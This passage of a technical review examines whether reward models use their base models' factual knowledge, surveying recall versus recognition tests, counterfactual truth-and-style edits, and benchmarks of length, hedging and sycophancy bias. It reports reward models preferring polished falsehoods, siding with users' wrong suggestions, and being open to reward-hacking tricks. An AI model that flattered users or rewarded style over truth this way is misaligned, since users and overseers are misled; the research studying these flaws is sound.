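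The basketball scores belonged to a wider check on commercial models, using events from 2002 to 2024. The researchers expected coverage in training data to be high for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, medium for basketball scores and low for lottery numbers. Models could neither produce nor verify the most poorly covered facts, could only verify facts with more coverage, and could do both for the best covered. The averages across the three datasets, with low reasoning effort, were:

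| Model | Produces the correct answer | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The smaller Gemini models accepted true answers far more often than they rejected false ones. More reasoning effort barely changed how often any model produced the right answer, but it made GPT 5.4 mini more likely to accept both true and false answers. Its acceptance rate for true answers rose to 0.91, and its rejection rate for false ones fell to 0.43.

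A fourth dataset, the weekly Billboard song chart, was used to look for traces of the updating effect. Models were asked whether a song held a given position in a given week. They rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than the song that held the position a week earlier or later.

The same weights can therefore give different answers when the task is to produce a fact and when it is to judge one, so a claim about what a model knows needs to name the task. Recognition is closer to what a reward model does, because a reward model is given the answer. Recall still matters because it measures what the policy can produce. The clearest evidence that a reward model fails to use the underlying model's knowledge comes from facts that the underlying model can both recall and recognize but the reward model ignores.

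### Facts that a model holds but rarely outputs

A model can store a fact and still fail every ordinary recall test for it. Calderon and colleagues looked for such facts by giving models the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact, cut off just before the answer. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of them, but could not directly recall about 26–34%.

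Rare facts accounted for much of this gap. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones, but it recalled only 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from obscure ones. Nearly all the models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. Missing knowledge is a much bigger problem for small models. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Many open reward models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their unknown group could be large.

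*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by how a model ranks answers instead of by a single answer. For a given question, K is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. K* is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The score can come from any function that uses the model, and Gekhman and colleagues compared several. One was the probability of generating the answer. Another was P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They also trained a linear probe on hidden states, using facts outside the test set.

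One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores to four of the six candidates:

| Scoring method | Volvo Buses (correct) | Volvo (correct) | BMW Group (wrong) | BMW (wrong) | K over all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.761 | 3/8 |
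| P(True) | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 8/8 |

The same ordering held across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat P(True), which always beat the generation probabilities. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms for the probe than for the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Researchers dispute whether probes reveal more than outputs do, but this doesn't affect the advantage of P(True) over the generation probabilities, because both use only the model's outputs.

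The extreme cases are facts that a model never outputs. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. For those questions, they added the correct answer by hand. The probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the correct answer to have a generation probability below 1%.

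A reward model that selects the best of many samples is limited to the answers the policy generates, even if it can identify the correct answer. Averaged over the three models, greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates where it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

K also allows a direct comparison between a reward model and its base, since the reward can serve as the scoring function. An experimenter can rank the same short answers once by the base model's P(True) and once by the reward. If the base model ranks them correctly and the reward model does not, the reward does not reflect knowledge that was available for judging. Style can have little effect on the result when the answers are short and similar in form, but a high K does not show that the reward would be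 higher for correct answers when the answers are longer.

### Bringing generators into line with validators

Part of the gap between producing and judging answers comes from how researchers measure it. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both answer a question correctly, but a model will write the common phrase more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argue that a low generation probability may reflect rare wording or competition among several right answers rather than a belief that the answer is wrong.

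Their correction compares two prompts. Let p_G be the probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a correct one, p_G′ its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one, and p_V the probability that the model judges it valid. For an idealised consistent agent, they derive

log [p_V / (1 − p_V)] = log p_G − log p_G′ + log r

A common phrase is likely under both prompts, so subtracting log p_G′ removes much of the effect of frequency. The remaining term, r, compares how likely the agent is to give the answer when it believes the answer is wrong and when it believes the answer is right. Rodriguez and colleagues assume r is 1, which they can't check directly.

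On questions that ask for a member of a category, the correction raised the chance that Gemma 2 9B, before any extra training, scored a correct answer above an incorrect one from about 67% to 81%. Sorting facts by raw generation probability will therefore put some in the wrong group only because the answer is an unusual string.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models to score answers in the order their own verdicts implied. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with preferences taken from the model's verdicts and some labelled examples added. On an instruction-following test, the chance that Gemma 2 9B's corrected generation score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one rose from 78% to 85%. The correlation between its generation scores and its verdicts rose from 0.36 to 0.63. The verdicts' accuracy stayed the same or improved in every setting tested.

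These results concern the ranking of fixed answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the models' most probable answers improved. If such training does enable a model to recall facts it could previously only recognise, a policy could produce facts that its base model could not. The experimenter would then need to test recall on both the trained policy and the checkpoint behind the reward model.

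## Editing facts and style separately

Once the experimenter has sorted facts by what the base model knows, the next step is to change answers and watch the score. The basic behavioural test uses four versions of one answer, combining a true or false claim with polished or plain writing. Suppose a reward model gives them these invented scores:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6.0 | 4.0 |
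| False | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The truth effect T is the average gain from making the claim true, and the style effect S is the average gain from polishing the writing:

T = ½ [R(true, polished) − R(false, polished) + R(true, plain) − R(false, plain)] = ½ (1.0 + 1.5) = 1.25

S = ½ [R(true, polished) − R(true, plain) + R(false, polished) − R(false, plain)] = ½ (2.0 + 2.5) = 2.25

This model does respond to truth, because the true version wins at both levels of polish. But the polished falsehood scores 5.0 and the plain truth only 4.0, so the Bradley–Terry probability that the falsehood is the better answer is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

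R(false, polished) − R(true, plain) = S − T

so a polished falsehood beats a plain truth exactly when the style effect is larger than the truth effect.

The experimenter repeats this over many facts and averages the results separately for facts the base model knows and facts it doesn't. If T were 1.25 for known facts and 1.10 for unknown ones, only the difference of 0.15 would be evidence that the reward model uses the base model's knowledge. It also helps to report how often the true version scores higher, because a few facts with very large gaps can raise the average.

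S depends on how heavily the experimenter edits the style, because an answer can gain a little polish or a lot, whereas a claim is either true or false. A finding that style outweighs truth therefore applies to the particular edits tested, and the most useful edits resemble the differences between answers the policy actually writes. Reward models also use different score scales, so comparing them requires the ratio T/S (0.56 here) or effects divided by the standard deviation of each model's scores.

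### How edits go wrong, and how RATE corrects them

A language model usually writes the four versions, with instructions to change one property and leave the rest alone, but it often changes other properties too. Suppose the original answer is true and plain, and the language model makes it false but also tidies the prose. The experimenter then compares the original's score of 4.0 with the new version's 5.0 and wrongly concludes that truth lowers the score by 1.0.

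Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. In the example, the rewriter would turn its false version back into a true one, and the experimenter would compare the two rewrites. Both are now polished, so the comparison is 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0, which at least has the right sign. In general, let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y that sets the property to w, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The effect for one answer is

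- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the property
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

and RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not interact with that of the property under study. The invented scores violate the second assumption, since truth adds 1.5 to the reward for plain answers and 1.0 for polished ones. RATE measures the effect of truth in the rewriter's polished style, so it returns 1.0 and underestimates the effect in the plain originals by a third.

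To check the method, the researchers needed a property whose true effect they could safely assume was near zero. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to reviews that did, knowing that their rewriter, GPT-4o, corrects typos without being asked. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 gave these scores to two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
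|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an apparent vowel effect of −2.4. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. Comparing the rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Across the dataset, the first two estimates also became more biased as the researchers added more typos, while the third, RATE, stayed close to zero.

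With the correction, RATE also found that length, complexity and helpfulness had much smaller effects on real reward models' scores than a plain comparison of answers with and without each property suggested. Some reported length bias may therefore come from evaluation data in which longer answers are also better in other ways.

Truth is harder to edit than length. A rewriter has to know a fact to restore it, so the instructions should supply both the true and the false claim. The rewriter may also hedge more when it writes a falsehood than when it corrects one, which would break the first assumption. And if it changes a date in one sentence but leaves the old date in another, the answer contradicts itself. A reward model could then catch the error without knowing the right date, by comparing the two dates much as Bertolazzi and colleagues' models compared two numbers.

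### Evidence that facts affect the score

An ordinary reward model's score doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains the score after each token towards a forecast of the final score, given the text so far. It does this by adding two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, one for the squared distance between each intermediate score and the final one, and one for jumps between neighbouring scores. With Qwen3-32B as the starting model, accuracy from the first half of each answer rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%.

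The Qwen3-32B version scored five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?":

| Answer | Movement of the score |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Reached the highest final score |
| "It is Rome" | Fell at the opening words, then rose sharply at "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Fell after "Rome", then partly recovered |
| "Rome, GA" (a city in the US state of Georgia) | Fell after "Rome" |
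| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Fell after "Rome" |

The answers with the true and false nicknames have the same form and nearly the same length, so comparing them almost isolates the effect of changing the fact. The score partly recovered after the true nickname but fell after the false one. Style also affected the score, which dropped when the answer included either two filler words or a correct detail that the question hadn't asked for.

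This is suggestive evidence from one easy question. "The City of Love" is also a less predictable continuation, so a scorer that only measured how predictable the text was might behave the same way. The intermediate scores are only approximate forecasts, and a drop can mean answers containing that phrase tend to end badly. The extra penalties also change the model, so the traces don't show what an ordinary reward model does halfway through an answer.

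The factuality set in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 475 prompts written by real users. Each prompt has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Nine language models wrote the answers, some normally and some under instructions to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer's accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

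Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model overall, got 84.6% of the factuality items right. A model that got each of three independent comparisons right 90% of the time would score 73%. The set does not hold style fixed, but it was not clearly easier or harder when all four answers came from the same model, which is some evidence that the scores don't mainly reflect a preference for one model's writing.

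Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which makes it possible to hold the starting model fixed and vary the preference data. These are the factuality scores of their best model for each combination:

| Starting model | Tulu preference data | Skywork preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% |

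The two reward models in each row started with the same knowledge, but their scores differed by 9 to 13 points. How well a reward model detects factual errors therefore depends on its preference training as well as on what its starting model knows. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs and the other has 80,000, so the difference in scores could come from the Tulu set's size or its content.

The researchers also varied where the wrong answers came from. The task was hardest when all the wrong answers were natural errors, meaning mistakes the language models had made without being told to. Deliberately induced errors can be odd enough to stand out, such as the claim that Test cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus". Related models are more likely to judge natural errors plausible, including the false candidates in *Inside-Out*. Experiments that rely on prompted falsehoods will therefore probably overestimate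 the truth effect on the mistakes a policy makes unprompted.

### When style and correctness conflict

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, measures the conflict between style and correctness by pairing correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In its Easy setting the correct answer is more elaborate, in Normal the styles match, and in Hard the incorrect answer is more elaborate. In the four-version test's terms, the score gap is T + S in Easy, the gain from truth alone in Normal, and T − S in Hard. The invented scores would give a gap of 3.5 in Easy and −1.0 in Hard.

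Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report results in *DynaCF* for three reward models from 2024 and two that they trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0% | 69.2% | 54.9% |
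| Qwen3-4B, trained in 2026 | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained in 2026 | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |

All five models can distinguish good answers from bad ones when the styles match, but their accuracy falls close to chance or below it when the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A newer starting model didn't prevent this, and the Qwen3-4B model chose the worse answer in nearly 59% of Hard pairs. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, so "better" doesn't always mean "factually correct". All five models also score well below Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest reward models.

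### Length, confidence and agreement in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did test that model in *One Bias After Another*, along with two other Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa. They ran a separate experiment for each kind of cue.

To test length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. To test confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. To test sycophancy, they had the user's message suggest an answer, and kept only questions where the reward model ranked the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

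| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
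| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa rewards length so strongly that it appears accurate on padded answers, although it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the lengths are similar. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to stop them from favouring long answers, and the models now penalise padding enough to choose a wrong answer more often. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padded versions and may have introduced some errors, so part of this penalty could be justified.

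The confidence experiment is a four-version test with hedging as the style. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All five models usually scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, although AllenAI-Llama-8B did the reverse on PlausibleQA, one of the four datasets. On GSM8K-MC, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

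The sycophancy results are the most informative about how reward models use knowledge. In every case, the reward model had already ranked the correct answer first, but adding one sentence from the user made it prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model can therefore let a fact decide its ranking in one context and override that fact in another, and a truth effect measured with neutral prompts may not hold when users state their own opinions.

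The researchers also tested whether particular language models' writing gets higher rewards. For each of ten models, they measured the probability it assigned to an answer compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward over 4,800 answers. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Because the researchers did not edit the answers in this test, the correlation could partly reflect differences in quality. Malik and colleagues separately found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. Test answers should therefore come from more than one language model, preferably including some unrelated to the reward model.

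### Removing a bias direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For hedging, they took the average final hidden state of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They removed it from each new hidden state h:

h′ = h − α (p·h) p

where α = 1 removes the component along p completely. Because the reward head is linear,

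w·h′ = (w − α (w·p) p)·h

so the edit is equivalent to giving the reward head new weights that ignore p. Nothing earlier in the network changes.

The hedging correction reduced the average penalty for hedging from between 9 and 31 points to between −4 and 2. The length correction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5% but lowered DeBERTa's from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that DeBERTa's apparent skill came from length. Combining the length, position and hedging corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a test closer to practical use, the corrected models chose among 64 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem, and their average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

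Removing the hedging direction also exposed information that the bias had hidden. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so its preference for confidence now depended on whether it could identify the answer. Part of this contrast is built into the comparison, because the direct correct answer's score helps determine both which group a question falls into and which version the model prefers.

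A direction that carries a bias can also carry something useful. In a related experiment, the researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with the model's accuracy. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Sycophancy was even harder to correct. On MMLU, the correction cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%, but it also cut agreement with helpful suggestions on questions the model had got wrong, from 82.6% to 37.2%.

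### Training against style cues

Counterfactual edits can also change what a reward model learns. The DynaCF method takes each training pair, strips superficial features such as formatting and stock phrases from the chosen answer, and checks how much the score gap moves. It gives the pair a sensitivity s, which is the average size of that movement plus a penalty whenever the preference flips. It then multiplies the pair's loss by

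weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If stripping the formatting reduced a pair's gap from 2.15 to 1.55, s would be 0.6 and the pair would keep 40% of its weight. The method thus reduces the influence of pairs that the current model ranks by style.

DynaCF raised accuracy in RM-Bench's Hard setting from 41.3% to 50.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-8B, with almost no change in Easy. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, Qwen3-4B's Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, apparently because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts the method was meant to find. Even the full method only brought Qwen3-4B up to chance, so making a model less sensitive to style doesn't automatically make it sensitive enough to correctness.

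*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models both to respond to real differences in quality and to ignore irrelevant ones. A language model improves or damages one real quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the better version becomes the chosen answer in a new pair. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model should learn to ignore the remaining differences between them. Removing the question from mathematical solutions is one way to test whether a reward model relies on differences unrelated to the question. The method raised average accuracy on the original RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

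If such training increases the truth effect, the added pairs may have taught the model to use facts it already held, or they may have taught it the facts themselves. Testing on known facts that do not appear in the added data can separate these explanations.

### Finding out which edits matter

The tests so far require the experimenter to guess which properties of an answer matter. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate this step in *RewardExplainer*. They train a language model to read two answers, knowing which one scored higher, and propose specific behaviours that might explain the gap. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. They use the results to train the first model further, so that it favours the kinds of proposal that pass.

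After this training, 38–48% of proposals passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o's proposals passed 35–38% of the time, and those from an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes passed 19–23% of the time. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass. More than half of the trained explainers' proposals still failed, so a plausible explanation of a score needs checking even when it comes from a model trained to explain scores.

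Requiring both checks gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits. Such a rewriter would make additions look effective, but it would also raise the score after removals. Additions succeeded more often than removals in eight of the nine trained set-ups, as expected if the rewriter had a mild tendency to improve answers.

He and colleagues examined 50 answer pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the model in the mitochondria example, and identified six rewarded behaviours that added little substance. These include padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details back, and more assertive phrasing. In their illustrations, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" or "You should expect around 70% accuracy". An experimenter can use such a list to choose the style edits for a four-version test. They could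 also run the explainer on pairs of true and false answers to see whether its proposed reasons for the lower score ever include the factual error, and whether correcting the error then raises the score.

To check that these behaviours mattered, the researchers added them to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on the resulting pairs. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain did not depend on the discovered behaviours. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%.

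### What scores cannot show about internal causes

If a four-version test shows a large truth effect on facts the base model knows and none on facts it doesn't, the score depends on something the base model learned. This could happen in at least two ways. The reward model might retrieve the owner of Beats Music and compare it with the name in the answer. Or it might respond to how probable the text is, since a base model that knows a fact usually assigns the true sentence a higher probability than the false one. Choosing false answers that the base model rates about as probable as the true ones makes the second explanation less plausible. But scores alone can't show which layers or attention heads produce the effect, or whether the policy uses the same ones for recall.

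A truth effect of zero could also have several causes. The network may not have retrieved the fact, or may have retrieved it without comparing it with the claim. It may have made the comparison but failed to carry the result to the last token, or the reward head may give that result no weight. All four failures produce the same scores but need different fixes. For example, adjusting the reward head could help only with the last.

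Fein and colleagues' sycophancy experiment leaves a similar question open. The reward models ranked the correct answer first until the user suggested a wrong one. The suggestion may have disrupted the comparison with the stored fact, or the comparison may have happened as before but been outweighed by a preference for agreeing with the user. Telling these apart requires measuring the hidden states with and without the suggestion.

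## Altering the question or the reasoning in technical answers

Checking a technical answer can require a calculation as well as a stored fact. *RelPRM* (2026), a paper on scoring solutions to problems with pictures, includes the step 20 cos(60°) = 10. Checking this step requires knowing that the cosine of 60° is one half and then multiplying by 20. A reward model that accepts 11 as the result may lack the fact, or it may have it but get the multiplication wrong.

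Technical solutions also tend to restate their questions. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about Jeff, who walks 3 miles to work and back again five times a week. The solution begins by adding the 3 miles there and the 3 miles back to get 6 miles a day. A reader could reconstruct most of the question from that line, and a reward model could likewise do well without seeing the question.

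### Removing and replacing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models depend on each part of their input. They used four open models. Two were process reward models from Skywork, built on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two were an outcome reward model and a process reward model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For the process reward models, the researchers used the score after the last step as the score for the whole solution.

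The first experiment used the smallest Skywork model and four sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K (school word problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, altered the input, and measured how much the score rose or fell.

| Change to the input | Movement of the score |
|---|---|
| Question deleted | Smallest |
| First half of the steps deleted | Larger |
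| Last half of the steps deleted | Often larger still |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final answer | Largest of the four deletions |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | Moderate |
| Numbers in the question replaced at random | Larger than for a swapped question, especially on GSM8K |

In a second experiment, each reward model picked the best of several sampled solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions for the Skywork model, and the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B wrote them for the other two. The figures are average accuracies over four problem sets.

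| Reward model | Solutions per question | No reward model | Full input | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process, 8B | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people had assumed. The Skywork result seems to be weak support for this. Deleting the question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the reward model had added only 2.1, so about a fifth of its contribution was lost. Differences this small are also noisy. On MATH500, accuracy was 0.6 points higher without the question, a difference of three problems out of 500. With the Llama reward models, where selection helped much more, deleting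 the question removed 29% and 23% of the gain.

The rest of the gain may have survived because the solutions restated their questions, or because the reward models' scores generally depend little on the question. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but swapping the questions tests whether the scores depend on the question at all. If they did not, swapping the question would do no more harm than deleting it. For both Llama reward models, swapping did far more harm and wiped out the whole benefit of selection, so these models must compare the question with the solution in some way.

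The reaction to changed numbers suggests the same thing. When Jeff's commute is changed to 8 miles, a solution that uses 3 is wrong, so its score should fall. But the researchers did not repeat this change in the selection experiment, so its effect on which solution is chosen is unknown.

A reward model can, without doing any arithmetic, notice that a question has an 8 where the solution has a 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues found similar number matching in small language models. A test of calculation should therefore change only a calculated result, leaving the question and the numbers copied from it unchanged.

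*RelPRM* describes such a test on 100 problems with pictures. One edit changed the 10 in the cosine step to 11. The researchers scored each edited step without the steps after it, so no later line could contradict the error. With arithmetic edits, the existing process reward model VisualPRM-8B scored the correct version higher in 95 of the 100 pairs. With edits that misdescribed a relation in the picture, it did so in 64, compared with about 50 for guessing. A reward model of this size can therefore be sensitive to arithmetic errors and still be poor at checking a claim against other evidence. A score that only followed the probability of the text might also pass the arithmetic test.

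### Rewording and logical faults

Tiwari and colleagues applied a wider range of edits to two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. An automated check confirmed that the harmless edits left the mathematics intact and that the harmful ones contained the intended fault. The researchers also inspected pairs by hand when the score moved by more than 0.5. These are the average changes in score:

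| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making the solution more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Deleting the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swapping the question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

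The style effect of these edits is close to zero. The effect of a logical fault depends on the fault and the model. As in the earlier experiments, changing the numbers in a question lowered scores much more than deleting the question did.

One edit added the unfounded assumption that two numbers in a problem were both greater than 20. Qwen's score fell by about 1 after many such edits but hardly moved after others. If nearly every change was close to −1 or 0, the average of −0.78 means that Qwen missed roughly a fifth of the edits. Skywork's much smaller average drop may partly reflect a different training objective. Its score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and an assumption that later steps never use need not change that chance. Qwen's developers trained their model to locate the first wrong step, and the researchers used its lowest step score as the score for the whole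 solution, so a single bad step can make that score low.

The paper's results for swapped questions conflict. According to its text, Skywork's score typically falls by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changes, but the average fall it reports is larger for Qwen. It is therefore unclear which model detects the mismatch better.

When Tiwari and colleagues changed only the numbers in the question, the Qwen model's score for the solution fell by 0.85, even though the solution was just as fluent as before. Their suggestion that process reward models detect fluent reasoning rather than correct reasoning is therefore too strong for that model. The models' insensitivity to wordiness may not be general, since *CoLD* (2025) reports that longer steps inflate process rewards regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

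The training data may explain why reward models miss some faults. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that these models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. A wrong solution usually has several correct steps before its first error, so correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones in the training data, which biases a model towards high scores.

Larger models can have the same weakness. On *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted both the correct steps and the first wrong one in 46% to 73% of flawed solutions, depending on the type of error. The best process reward model also trailed the best language model by more in logic and science than in mathematics. Among models of equal size, those trained on material beyond mathematics did better, so a reward model's good results in mathematics are a poor guide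 to its performance in science.

### Errors that the rest of the solution supports

A wrong step is harder to catch when the later steps follow correctly from it. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) gives an example in which a solution reaches πr²/(2πr) = 20 and then drops the 2, leaving r²/r = 20. The next step, r = 20, follows from that line, and nothing later in the solution contradicts the error. The right answer is 40.

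The paper's own method, which scores the steps both forwards and backwards, has trouble with this case. Later steps can expose an error only if they conflict with it. Scoring backwards helped on another problem, where a miscalculated step scored 0.05 backwards and 0.46 forwards.

Such errors seem to become more common as the models that write the solutions improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models, ranging from an open model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, judge solutions written by the same 15 models. These LLM judges wrote out their reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. The solutions covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural language reasoning problems.

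To keep the comparison fair, error detection was measured only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed a similar drop, so the drop does not depend on the two Qwen models being related. Most judges reliably accepted correct solutions, whichever model had written them.

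The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These faults became rarer as the generators got stronger. In the case studies, strong generators made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. These findings support the explanation but don't prove it, because strong generators' errors may differ in other ways too. Either way, a truth effect measured on a weak model's errors may shrink when the reward model scores a stronger policy.

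The study also shows judges drawing on their own ability to solve problems. They often worked out an answer and compared it with the solution's, which can lead to wrong judgments when the problem is hard. On a set of hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

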